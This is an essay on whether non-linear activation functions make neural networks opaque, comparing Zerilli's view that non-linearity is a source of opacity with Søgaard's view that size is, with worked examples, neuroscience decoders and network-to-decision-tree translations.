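# Does non-linearity make neural networks opaque?

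## What opacity means and what an activation function does

An artificial neural network is a program that computes with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total, and passes on the result. In almost every network in use, the activation function is non-linear, which means roughly that its graph is not a straight line. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them over many rounds until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

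Neural networks read medical scans, translate text and write software, but the people who build them mostly cannot explain why a network gives one output and not another. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity. Many authors attribute it to non-linear activation functions. Others attribute it to the number of parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers), which is in the billions for large language models, and some consider non-linearity one of several causes.

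The cause of a network's opacity determines which remedies could work. If the cause is non-linearity, replacing the network with a linear approximation should make it understandable. If the cause is the number of parameters, a linear approximation with a million coefficients will help very little, and the remedy is to shrink the network. If the cause is how the network arranges information internally, a small or linear version may still be hard to understand until someone reorganises it so that its parts match concepts people already have.

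### Opacity

Most philosophical work on opacity starts from a definition that Humphreys (2009) wrote for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process. Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether X can justify the result. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. On this account, computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through too many steps for any person or group to examine.

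The definition makes opacity relative to a person, so a network can be opaque to a patient and less so to the engineer who trained it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI that follows Jenna Burrell's classification, separates opacity that comes from deliberate concealment, from a user's lack of technical training, and from a mismatch between the system and human cognition. Only the mismatch matters here, since activation functions have nothing to do with concealment or a user's training. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, likewise considers only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people.

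A process may remain opaque even to someone who knows every element of it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know the values of all the variables one step earlier, without grasping which of those earlier values caused the result. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one computation had gone differently. Susan lacks understanding, which a definition of opacity that mentions only knowledge of elements leaves out.

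Beisbart's second objection is to the word "element". If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation no longer counts as opaque. Dividing it into single additions gives too many to know, but then it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) treat opacity similarly broadly, as a barrier that keeps people from knowing or understanding how a system produces its results.

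A neural network can be opaque in two ways, because a learning system involves two procedures, the one that does the learning and the one that the learning produces. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how in general the training data produced its parameters. Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application. What in the application led to the refusal is a question about inference, while how thousands of past loans led to the network's weights is a question about training.

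Publishing a network's weights settles neither question. Anyone with the weights can reproduce every step of the arithmetic for a given input, and in that sense the system is a "mathematical glass box", a phrase Zerilli borrows in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. But the record of that arithmetic is a series of products and sums for one input. It does not show what role each part plays in producing the output, which is what someone asking "why" wants to know. Rerunning the network on a slightly different input yields another record of the same kind. According to Creel, the information is all present, but not in the form of reasons that a person could take as an explanation. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) goes further and argues that for many people the learned parameters are the wrong thing to know about.

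The weights are even less useful for understanding training. They result from many small adjustments, each of which depended on the current batch of examples and on the weights left by the previous adjustments. The final weights contain no record of that sequence. A complete log of the adjustments would be far longer than the list of weights, and anyone reading it would be in Susan's position.

### What happens in one layer

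The standard formula for a layer is

h = σ(Wx + b).

Here x is the list of input numbers, W is a table (matrix) of weights with one row for each unit, b is a list of constants (biases), and σ is the activation function, which acts on each unit's total separately. The result h is the input to the next layer. *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter from MIT, describes a network with three inputs (say height, weight and age), four units in a single internal layer, and one output. The internal layer has 12 weights and 4 biases, and the output needs 4 more weights, so 20 numbers determine the whole function. The output is a weighted sum with no activation function.

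Three activation functions are especially common. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Earlier networks usually used curves of this shape, partly because researchers feared that a sudden change of slope would make training unstable. Large experiments showed that it did not, and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, became the usual choice. ReLU is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, introduced a smooth variant, the GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. ReLU keeps its input or replaces it with zero depending only on the input's sign, whereas GELU scales the input by an amount that depends on its value.

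| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |

GELU and ReLU give nearly the same output except near zero, where GELU's output can be slightly negative. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a catalogue of 400 activation functions, gives z times the sigmoid of 1.702z as a convenient approximation to GELU.

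BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), but most current large language models use a gated design called SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU block computes two sets of weighted sums from the same input, applies a smooth function to one set (z times the sigmoid of z, known as SiLU or Swish), and multiplies the two sets together, unit by unit. This multiplication is itself non-linear, so the layer stays non-linear even if the smooth function is replaced with a straight line. *Ghost in the Kernel* notes that Swish becomes the straight line z/2 at one setting, and that the block can still compute the squares of its inputs at that setting.

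A ReLU network computes an exact linear formula within each of many regions of its inputs, which makes it convenient for proving theorems. Networks with smooth activation functions have no such regions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) surveyed architectures and found that the vast majority of modern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use smooth functions. Applying theorems about ReLU networks to those models therefore requires some care.

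### Why networks need the activation function

A map is linear if adding two inputs adds their outputs and multiplying an input multiplies the output by the same factor. Multiplying by a matrix is linear in this sense. (With a bias the map is strictly speaking "affine", though people often go on calling it linear.) Now take two layers and leave out σ. The first turns x into W₁x and the second turns that into W₂(W₁x). Matrix multiplication is associative, so

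W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x,

and W₂W₁ is itself just one matrix. Biases change nothing important. If one layer computes 3x + 1 and the next doubles its input and adds 5, the pair computes 2(3x + 1) + 5 = 6x + 7, which a single layer could have done. The same goes for a hundred layers. Hendrycks and Gimpel accordingly describe the choice of activation as a necessary one, without which the network would be a "deep linear classifier".

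A network with 1,000 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units each has three million weights. Without activation functions, the layers collapse into a single matrix with one million entries, so removing the non-linearity also removes, in effect, two thirds of the parameters. If the result is easier to understand, it is not obvious whether that is because it is linear or because it has fewer parameters.

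What σ adds shows up in a network with only two hidden units. Give them the weights 1 and −1, set the biases to zero, and add their outputs. With ReLU the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

the absolute value of x. For x = 3 the units output 3 and 0; for x = −3 they output 0 and 3. The sum is 3 both times. Keep the same weights but drop the activation function, and the network computes x + (−x) = 0 for every input. No choice of weights would rescue the version without σ, because the absolute value is not linear: |3| + |−3| is 6, while |3 + (−3)| is 0.

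Weights alone do not determine what a network computes, because the same weights give different results with other activation functions. GELU produces a rounded V, with a value of about 0.68 at x = 1 and about 2.99 at x = 3. The sigmoid produces the constant 1, since the sigmoid of −x is 1 minus the sigmoid of x.

The example also shows why people suspect that non-linearity makes networks opaque. In a linear model, raising a given input by one always changes the output by the same amount. For |x|, it raises the output by one if x is zero or more, and lowers it by one if x is −1 or less. Two cases are easy to keep track of, but a large network could have a great many more.

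### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

Authors who connect non-linearity with opacity do not always make it clear what the connection is supposed to be. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the global politics of AI, is typical: as models gain parameters and training data, it argues, the mapping from input to output becomes "increasingly non-linear, distributed, and irreducible to simple causal narratives", and the result is a black box. Size, non-linearity and distributed representation all appear in one breath. (More parameters would not, by themselves, make a linear model any less linear.)

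The sentence "non-linearity makes a model opaque" can mean at least three things. The first is that non-linearity is sufficient for opacity, so every model with a non-linear activation function is opaque. A single transparent non-linear model would refute this, and the two-unit network above looks like a candidate. The second is that non-linearity is necessary for opacity, so a model without it is never opaque. An opaque linear model would refute this. The third is that non-linearity contributes to opacity, so non-linearity and another factor, such as a very large number of units, together produce more opacity than the other factor would alone.

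Non-linearity could contribute to opacity even if it is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Similarly, rain contributes to car crashes, though it is not enough to cause one and cars also crash on dry roads. A single example cannot establish or refute a contribution in general. That requires comparing models that differ only in their activation functions, which is hard to do because stacked linear layers collapse into a single one. It also requires a notion of opacity that allows for degrees. Beisbart's does, but on Humphreys's definition a person either knows all the relevant elements or does not.

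The practical advice also differs. If non-linearity is sufficient for opacity, shrinking a network will never make it transparent while it keeps its activation functions. If non-linearity is necessary for opacity, removing it always makes the network transparent. If it only contributes, linearising a network might help a lot or hardly at all, depending on what else makes it opaque.

Zerilli holds that non-linearity is itself a source of opacity, and that neural networks are opaque in a "categorically different" way from linear models that are merely large. A rival view is that a large number of parameters is enough to make inference opaque, while non-linearity is not. This view rests on a test that adds one property at a time to a transparent model. Mann and colleagues count non-linear activation functions among the interactions that make a system complex, but complexity is only one of the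 eight sources of opacity they distinguish.

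## The view that non-linearity is itself a source of opacity

A linear model with ten thousand terms is hard to follow because it exceeds a person's memory or patience. According to Zerilli, neural networks pose a different problem because the effects of their inputs depend on one another, and more patience may not be enough to separate them.

### Three kinds of access

Zerilli distinguishes three kinds of access an expert can have to a model. A model is tractable if its output follows from its inputs and parameters by explicit calculation, which is true of every technical system. It is intelligible if an expert can inspect it, even if only a piece at a time. It is fathomable if a person can take in the whole model at once. Zerilli's test for fathomability, borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person given the inputs and parameters could work through every calculation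 in a reasonable time.

Zerilli sorts familiar kinds of model as follows.

| Kind of system | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear regression | yes | yes | yes |
| Extensions of regression, long rule lists, boosted decision trees, random forests | yes | yes | no |
| Convolutional networks, support vector machines, humans | yes | no | no |

According to Zerilli, a linear model with few inputs is fathomable, and one with many more inputs is no longer fathomable but still intelligible. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible, because they model non-linear relationships and take in an extremely large number of features. Zerilli adds that training sets their parameters with little human direction. So Zerilli does not blame non-linearity alone. But a large linear model also has many features, and training sets its parameters too, so non-linearity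 has to explain why deep networks are less intelligible.

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, and the weight on existing debt is −2. An analyst can tell from that weight, without reading the other 9,999, that an extra unit of debt lowers any applicant's score by two points if nothing else changes. Now suppose the bank instead uses a network in which one hidden unit computes ReLU(income − debt). No single number describes the effect of debt on this unit, because the effect depends on income. For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, an extra unit of debt lowers the unit's output from 2 to 1. For an applicant with an income of 2 and the same debt, the output stays at zero. The output then goes into other units, so whether a change in it affects the score depends on still more inputs.

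This is what Zerilli means by the "multifarious effects of multiple input interactions". A curved response to a single input would cause much less trouble, since the analyst could draw the curve. Theorems in computational complexity somewhat support the argument, since certain questions about a model's behaviour are computationally easy to answer for linear models and much harder for networks.

Zerilli also draws on a distinction that David Marr made in 1977. Marr, who studied the mind as a computing system, thought that some phenomena can be explained by a systematic analysis of the task, while others depend on many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Zerilli puts neural networks in the second group. If a network has no description simpler than itself, then nobody can summarise it without leaving something out, and it is deeply opaque. But a non-linear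 activation function does not guarantee that a network lacks a simpler description. The two-unit network that computes |x| has a short one, "the absolute value of x". Researchers have to study a large trained network to find out whether it has one too.

### What linearity helps to explain

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, approach the subject from law, where the concern is how to hold people accountable for decisions they make with algorithms. They list linearity among the properties that make a model easy to understand. They also distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness, two complaints that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can examine it directly and still not understand it, and nonintuitive if they understand its rules but the statistical relationships behind them defy intuition.

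Linearity helps only with inscrutability. If the bank's weighted sum includes a small positive weight on applications that arrive on a Tuesday, the analyst can read the rule and state exactly what it does to a score, but still have no idea why Tuesday applicants should be better borrowers. Selbst and Barocas would have the analyst look for an explanation in the process that produced the model, including the options its developers considered and rejected. In this report's terms, a linear model may be free of inference-opacity and still leave people puzzled about the world it describes.

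### Decoders of brain activity

In neuroscience, researchers have moved from linear models to neural networks for decoding brain activity. A brain-machine interface records activity from electrodes in the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder turns the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, compares three kinds of decoder and argues that the field has gained accuracy by sacrificing understanding.

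The oldest of them is the population vector algorithm, which Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner published in 1986. It assumes that each neuron fires most for movements in one preferred direction, and that its firing rate falls off as the cosine of the angle from that direction. To predict a movement, the algorithm adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron is firing. If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires at a strength of 10 and one whose preferred direction is left fires at 3, the predicted movement is mostly down, about 17 degrees towards the left. The algorithm also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Both assumptions are false, but the algorithm worked well enough that researchers used it for nearly three decades.

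Decoders based on the Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues brought to this field in 2006, keep a linear relation between neural activity and movement. They also predict where the movement is heading and update that prediction as new recordings come in, which smooths out noise that would otherwise make the cursor jitter.

The newest kind is a recurrent neural network, a network with feedback loops. Researchers train it to associate recordings with intended movements, without giving it any information about what the neurons represent. In tests by Sussillo and colleagues, users reached targets sooner with such a network than with a Kalman filter. A later version also handled day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses better. Its designers chose a non-linear model because they thought the real relation between motor cortex and arm movement was probably non-linear.

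Chirimuuta judges these decoders by a standard from the philosopher Henk de Regt: a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what it implies without doing exact calculations. The population vector algorithm easily meets this standard, since anyone can imagine the "left" neuron firing more and see roughly how the output would change. The recurrent network does not, because its builders cannot say even roughly how the firing rate relates to the speed of the intended movement. They therefore cannot use the network to explain why motor cortex would encode movement in one way rather than another.

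She thinks the older models are intelligible because scientists can draw them as a circuit, the models contain explicit assumptions about the neural code, they are linear, and their builders know the function they compute. Linearity helps because the output changes in proportion to the input. Without it, she writes, rough prediction is harder, though not impossible if people know the function. She doubts that progress in taking networks apart will remove the problem altogether. Even written out in full, a trained network's equations would be non-linear and have far more terms than the older models' equations, and looking at them would not give a neuroscientist the same feel for what happens when a variable changes.

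This is good evidence that the networks are harder to understand than the models they replaced, but much weaker evidence that non-linearity is the reason, because all four characteristics and the number of terms changed together. A linear equation with tens of thousands of terms would also be hard to take in at a glance.

Chirimuuta's other case, the visual system, counts against a strict version of the view. The early models of cells in the retina and visual cortex add up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view, then pass the sum through a non-linear function to get a firing rate. A single unit of a neural network does roughly the same thing. A later generation of models adds an interaction, in the form of a formula for how cells with different preferences inhibit one another. Chirimuuta rates both generations as intelligible, and calls the convolutional networks that replaced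 them opaque. So on her assessment, neither a non-linear function nor an interaction was enough to make a model unintelligible.

### Understanding the model and understanding the brain

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta has confused how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps scientists understand something else. They grant that accurate models may be harder to understand. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they may learn more about it from a difficult model they partly understand than from an easy one they fully understand.

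Their example has a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers, x₁ + x₂, which he does perfectly, but his model leaves out so much that his predictions are poor. Alice has a model with five predictors and estimates

0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

in her head. She makes mistakes, sometimes mixes up the multipliers, and always forgets the fifth predictor. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, and Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, she understands the system better.

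Alice calculates a weighted sum. She can forget the fifth predictor because the other four terms mean the same thing without it, and the resulting error is no larger than the missing term. If the forgotten factor multiplied the rest, her answer could be wrong by any amount, and if that factor were zero, she could infer nothing from the four terms she remembered. So the example shows that it can be useful to understand part of a model with more terms, but not that this is possible for the models Zerilli is worried about, whose parts interact heavily.

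Chirimuuta could also object that the example measures understanding by predictive success, which she refuses to do. Crook and Kästner have broader criteria, though, including the ability to answer many questions about a phenomenon and to intervene on it, and they accept that only research can settle whether complex networks meet them. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, treats the matter as an unresolved controversy and asks under what conditions networks could provide explanatory understanding.

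Crook and Kästner's paper draws a different distinction that is more useful for understanding the opacity of the networks themselves. An explanation may be missing because nobody designed the model's workings, or it may be available but too complicated to follow. Reverse engineering could supply a missing explanation, but that explanation might still be complicated. Non-linearity plausibly contributes to both problems. Training also sets the weights of a linear regression automatically, but each coefficient gives the effect of one input on the output. A trained network's weights have no such ready interpretation, so somebody has to work one out.

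### Readable models that are not linear

Suppose a small linear classifier uses a handful of words to estimate the probability that a product review is positive. A rule is then added that reports "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The combined model is non-linear, because as the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5 to 0.95, the answer changes from "confident" to "not confident" and back. Anyone who understood the classifier would still understand it after the rule was added.

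If linearity were necessary for intelligibility, this model would be unintelligible, which is absurd. Zerilli does not quite commit himself to that requirement. He says that linear models are intelligible, which leaves room for some non-linear ones to be intelligible too, and he calls models inscrutable when they are non-linear and also have very large feature spaces. The example therefore refutes the claim that non-linearity is sufficient for opacity, but not Zerilli's claim about non-linearity combined with size.

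A more awkward problem is that Zerilli's table counts decision trees, random forests and boosted models as intelligible, though none of them is linear in its inputs. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then questions, such as "Is income below 30? If so, is debt above 10?" A random forest combines the answers of many such trees, and a boosted model adds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The questions also interact, since in this example debt matters only when income is low. The table also errs in the other direction by grouping support vector machines with convolutional networks, even though the simplest support vector machine is a linear model. It separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

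Trees cause another problem, because a ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree that branches on which units are switched on. If trees are always intelligible, rewriting the network this way makes it intelligible, even though it still computes the same thing. The objection that the tree would be far too big to read relies on size, but Zerilli allows large collections of trees to count as intelligible.

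People regard many non-linear scientific models as triumphs of understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who modelled the electrical impulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a few parameters. Their equations are non-linear, and the variables interact. The same article describes a transformer that learned to predict planets' movements from simulated orbits without finding the laws behind them. The law of gravity, which it did not find, is also non-linear because the force falls with the square of the distance, but physicists can immediately say that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

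### Reading a model part by part

Zerilli's argument is stronger if it is about separable parts instead of linearity. A person cannot take in a very large model all at once and so has to read it in pieces. This works only if what the reader learns from each piece stays true whatever the other pieces are. Every coefficient in a linear model meets this condition, so linearity guarantees that reading in pieces will work, at least for understanding how each input affects the output.

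Other models can have the same advantage. An additive model gives each input its own curve and sums the results, so a reader can study the curve for age without knowing the one for income, however much either curve bends. Trees and rule lists offer a weaker form of this advantage. A reader can follow one path through a tree and learn what happens to every case that takes it, but in a forest of 500 trees that path determines only one tree's contribution. Zerilli could reasonably call an additive model intelligible and doubt that the forest is.

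In this version of the argument, non-linear activation functions matter because they let inputs interact across the whole network. Reading half the coefficients of a million-term linear model is enough to learn exactly how half the inputs affect the output, but reading half the weights of a network may not be enough to learn how even one input does. The number of parameters does not fully explain this difference.

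It is unclear whether non-linearity makes a network's opacity different in kind from that of a huge linear model. Zerilli calls the network's opacity "in-principle" in a sense, but on the grounds that tracing the interactions is practically impossible, and practical limits also prevent a reader from following a huge linear model. If only three inputs interacted, a patient person could trace everything. The network may also have separable parts of some other sort, such as groups of units that do one recognisable job, and a reader who found them could go through it piece by piece.

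## The view that size, not non-linearity, makes networks opaque

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard argues that people cannot explain what a network does because it has too many parameters. He holds that a linear model with that many parameters would be opaque too, and so denies that this opacity is unique to neural networks.

### Five properties and one test

Søgaard examines five properties that other authors have blamed for opacity. Networks are large, continuous (they compute with smoothly varying quantities rather than yes-or-no symbols) and non-linear. They are also "instrumental", because nobody has assigned a meaning to their internal quantities, and "incremental", because training adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples. He considers separately whether each property is sufficient for what he calls "inference-opacity" and for what he calls "training-opacity".

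Søgaard tests one property at a time by adding it, in the most natural way, to a small model that people already find transparent. If the result is opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity, and he calls it a source. He points out that removing a property from a network fails as a test if opacity has several sources. Similarly, a book may be hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences will not make it easy.

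He starts with two kinds of model. One is a small decision tree, such as one that labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". The other is Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each input separately. To classify film reviews, for example, it records how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews, then combines the evidence from all the words. On a logarithmic scale, this combination is a weighted sum, so Naive Bayes is a linear model.

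| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | yes | no | Naive Bayes with a million parameters |
| Continuity | no | no | small Naive Bayes models, which compute with probabilities |
| Non-linearity | no | no | small decision trees |
| Instrumentality | no | no | small topic models, which group words without ready-made labels |
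| Incrementality | no | yes, unless the order of the examples makes no difference to the final model | perceptrons |

On this view, a person can explain a classifier's verdict when it depends on only a few words. A 50-word film review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and the explanation is that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, the lists of words become too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. Some problems can be solved using only a few inputs, but many cannot.

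In this example, though, the input grows, and the model does not have to grow with it. Common versions of Naive Bayes use only the words that occur in the review, so a model that covers a million words needs just five of them to classify a five-word review. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves reaches any answer in about 20 questions. A model overloads memory when too many parameters affect one output. In a dense network nearly all of the parameters can affect it, but in other models a tiny fraction may, so the total number of parameters is only a rough guide.

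Søgaard argues that size does not cause training-opacity, because each parameter in a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple proportion that anyone could compute from the data. Here he accepts an explanation that takes one parameter at a time, though he rejected that kind of explanation for inference. If he accepted it for inference too, a huge Naive Bayes model would be transparent in both respects, and his view would be close to Zerilli's, that large linear models remain intelligible.

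Training-opacity comes from incrementality instead. The perceptron, an early linear classifier, changes its weights whenever it makes a mistake, so its final weights can depend on the order of the examples. Søgaard thinks even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, since training may have adjusted each parameter in response to thousands or millions of examples, and nobody normally records their order. Training history doesn't affect inference-opacity. A random number generator could, with enormous luck, produce exactly the weights that another network reached by training, and the two networks would be equally hard to explain.

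Søgaard makes an exception for incremental algorithms that produce the same model whatever the order of the training data, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees. This exception gives non-linearity a possible role that he does not discuss. Linear regression trained in small batches also settles on the same weights in any order, given suitable step sizes and no redundant inputs. Networks with non-linear hidden layers are generally not guaranteed to do so, and Søgaard notes that they settle in local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve. So non-linearity may contribute to training-opacity, although the perceptron shows that training can be opaque without it. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), a thorough conceptual analysis of why learning is opaque is still lacking.

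### Tax brackets and thresholds

Søgaard's main evidence on non-linearity is that small decision trees are non-linear and people understand them. He adds that the activation functions themselves are familiar. Sigmoid curves describe how crop yield falls as soil gets saltier, and ReLU works like a simple tax system. Suppose a country charges nothing on the first 10,000 of income, 20% on income between 10,000 and 50,000, and 40% on anything above that. The tax is then

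0.2 · ReLU(income − 10,000) + 0.2 · ReLU(income − 50,000).

Someone who earns 60,000 pays 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000. This calculation is a ReLU network with two hidden units, and people who have never heard of ReLU can follow it.

An obvious reply is that understanding one threshold does not mean understanding a sequence of them. Søgaard answers with a two-step example:

- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise;
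- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise.

| Range of x | First step, f(x) | Result, g(x) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or less | x | x | 10 gives 10 |
| above 15, up to 30 | x | 4x + 3 | 20 gives 83 |
| above 30 | 3x + 4 | 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19 | 40 gives 499 |

Two thresholds produce three cases, each with a simple formula. Søgaard concedes that a longer sequence would be harder to trace, but says the difficulty would come from its length, and so from size.

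He calls these steps ReLUs, which is not quite right. As x passes 15, the result jumps from 15 to 63, and as x passes 30, it jumps from 123 to 379. A ReLU network cannot jump, because ReLU has a bend at zero but no gap, and adding or chaining such functions never creates one. The slip does no harm to the argument, since a continuous function with the same slopes is just as easy to follow:

x + 3 · ReLU(x − 15) + 8 · ReLU(x − 30).

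It equals x up to 15, then 4x − 45 up to 30, then 12x − 285.

A more serious limitation is that the example has only one input, so it contains no interactions, which are what Zerilli worries about. The tree for coloured blocks does contain an interaction, and it is still transparent. Changing a block from red to blue turns a cylinder's label from 1 to 0 but a box's label from 0 to 1, so the effect of colour depends entirely on shape.

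### Non-linearity in a large model

These examples confirm that non-linearity is not sufficient for inference-opacity. Søgaard also writes that it is "simply not a source of inference-opacity", which sounds stronger, but by "source" he means a sufficient condition. His test cannot settle whether non-linearity contributes to opacity in combination with size, because it adds each property to a small model and so misses any property that causes opacity only in large ones.

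Søgaard classes large models as opaque whether they are linear or non-linear, and his definitions do not allow for degrees of opacity. Yet he grants that the dependencies between a network's parts add to its complexity, and that non-linear activations probably require more mental effort than linear ones. He therefore accepts most of the case for thinking that non-linearity contributes to opacity. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), for instance, attributes the opacity of trained networks largely to their "extremely high dimensionality and nonlinearity", together with the way training sets their weights. Søgaard's table of verdicts is consistent with this explanation.

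He considers the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once. His first reply is that some networks do not have all five. Some use binary parameters, and many, he says, omit non-linear activation functions, though he gives no examples of the latter. The remaining three properties, size, instrumentality and incrementality, also occur together in other learning algorithms, including online random forests, which update a collection of decision trees as new data arrive. Since small online random forests are transparent, he concludes that instrumentality and incrementality together are not enough for inference-opacity.

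That conclusion seems right, but it concerns a different pair of properties from the one at issue here, which is size and non-linearity. Random forests cannot help to separate these two because they are non-linear themselves. Søgaard also mentions that people often call random forests inherently transparent, though his own view of size implies that a large one is opaque.

In his second reply, he proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no model is both small and inference-opaque, having found no example of one in the literature. If he is right, size is necessary for inference-opacity as well as sufficient. Non-linearity could still matter, though, because the hypothesis sets no threshold for what counts as small. Perhaps experts can explain linear models with up to 500 parameters but non-linear ones only up to 50. Every opaque model would then be large for its kind, as the hypothesis requires,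 but non-linear models would become opaque at a smaller size.

Without a stated size limit, the hypothesis is also hard to refute. If no expert could explain a network with 60 parameters, a defender could reply that 60 is too many. Testing the hypothesis would require setting a limit in advance and then looking for opaque models below it, which is in effect what researchers who take apart tiny networks do. Søgaard acknowledges that he cannot prove size is the only sufficient source of opacity.

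### Two claims about real networks

Søgaard supports his case with two claims about networks in general, each based on another paper. The first is that deep networks often compute nearly linear functions, which "shallow, linear networks" can approximate very closely, yet the deep networks still seem opaque. If true, this would be strong evidence, because full-sized networks would remain opaque with hardly any non-linearity.

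The paper Søgaard cites does not support it. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained deep networks to recognise speech and images, then showed that shallow networks could sometimes do as well when trained to imitate the deep networks' outputs. In some cases the shallow networks needed no more parameters than the deep ones. But each shallow network had a layer of between 8,000 and 400,000 ReLU units, which made it non-linear, and Ba and Caruana did not claim that a network can do without non-linearity. Some of the shallow networks also had a linear layer in front of the ReLU units, which may explain Søgaard's wording. That layer only speeds up training and can be multiplied into the next layer's weights afterwards.

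Even the result about depth has limits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, Ba and Caruana's shallow network had about 30 times as many parameters as the deep network it imitated. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to Be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras, Caruana and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with a fairer limit on size. They trained imitators on the outputs of a group of 16 deep networks that together classified 93.8% of test images correctly. An imitator with 31.6 million parameters and one ordinary hidden layer reached 70.2%. An imitator with the same number of parameters but four convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights across the whole image, reached 92.6%. All the imitators used ReLU, so the experiment did not test a linear one.

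Søgaard's second claim, that one can generally translate networks into decision trees, is better supported. He uses it to object to Zerilli's ranking of trees above networks. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives an exact translation. For a given input, each ReLU unit in the first layer is on if a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero, and off otherwise. The tree starts by testing these sums. Once it is known which first-layer units are on, each unit in the second layer also depends on a fixed weighted sum of the original inputs, which the tree tests next. Each path ends in a linear formula for the output.

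The translation can be useful for tiny networks. Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute x², using a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them. The tree had 16 leaves, but most required contradictory answers, such as x being below −1.16 and also above 0.32, and only five remained. Aytekin could see from their uneven boundaries that the network had not learned that x² is symmetrical. For x above 1, the tree's formula is 3.47x − 2.83, which gives about 4.1 at x = 2, close to the correct 4. At x = 5, well outside the range of the training examples, it gives 14.5 instead of 25.

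However, these trees differ from the ones people find easy to read. An ordinary tree might test whether income is below 30, whereas a translated tree tests weighted sums of all the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so a single test could involve 3,072 weights. Zerilli could consistently call ordinary trees intelligible and translated ones unintelligible. The number of leaves can also double with every unit, and Aytekin calls a tree for a first layer of just 64 units "already intractable". With the smooth activation functions of most modern language models, an exact tree would need infinitely many branches, so it could not be built in practice.

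### Two meanings of size

The translation also shows that "size" is ambiguous, because a network and its equivalent tree can differ greatly in size even though they give the same output for every input. Aytekin's network for x² has 13 parameters and its tree has 14. For another small task, separating two interlocking crescents of points, the network has 15 and the tree has 39. The difference can be much larger for a related type of network. Jaakkola and Lee prove in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units of this type can represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves, so 20 units can represent a tree with more than a million.

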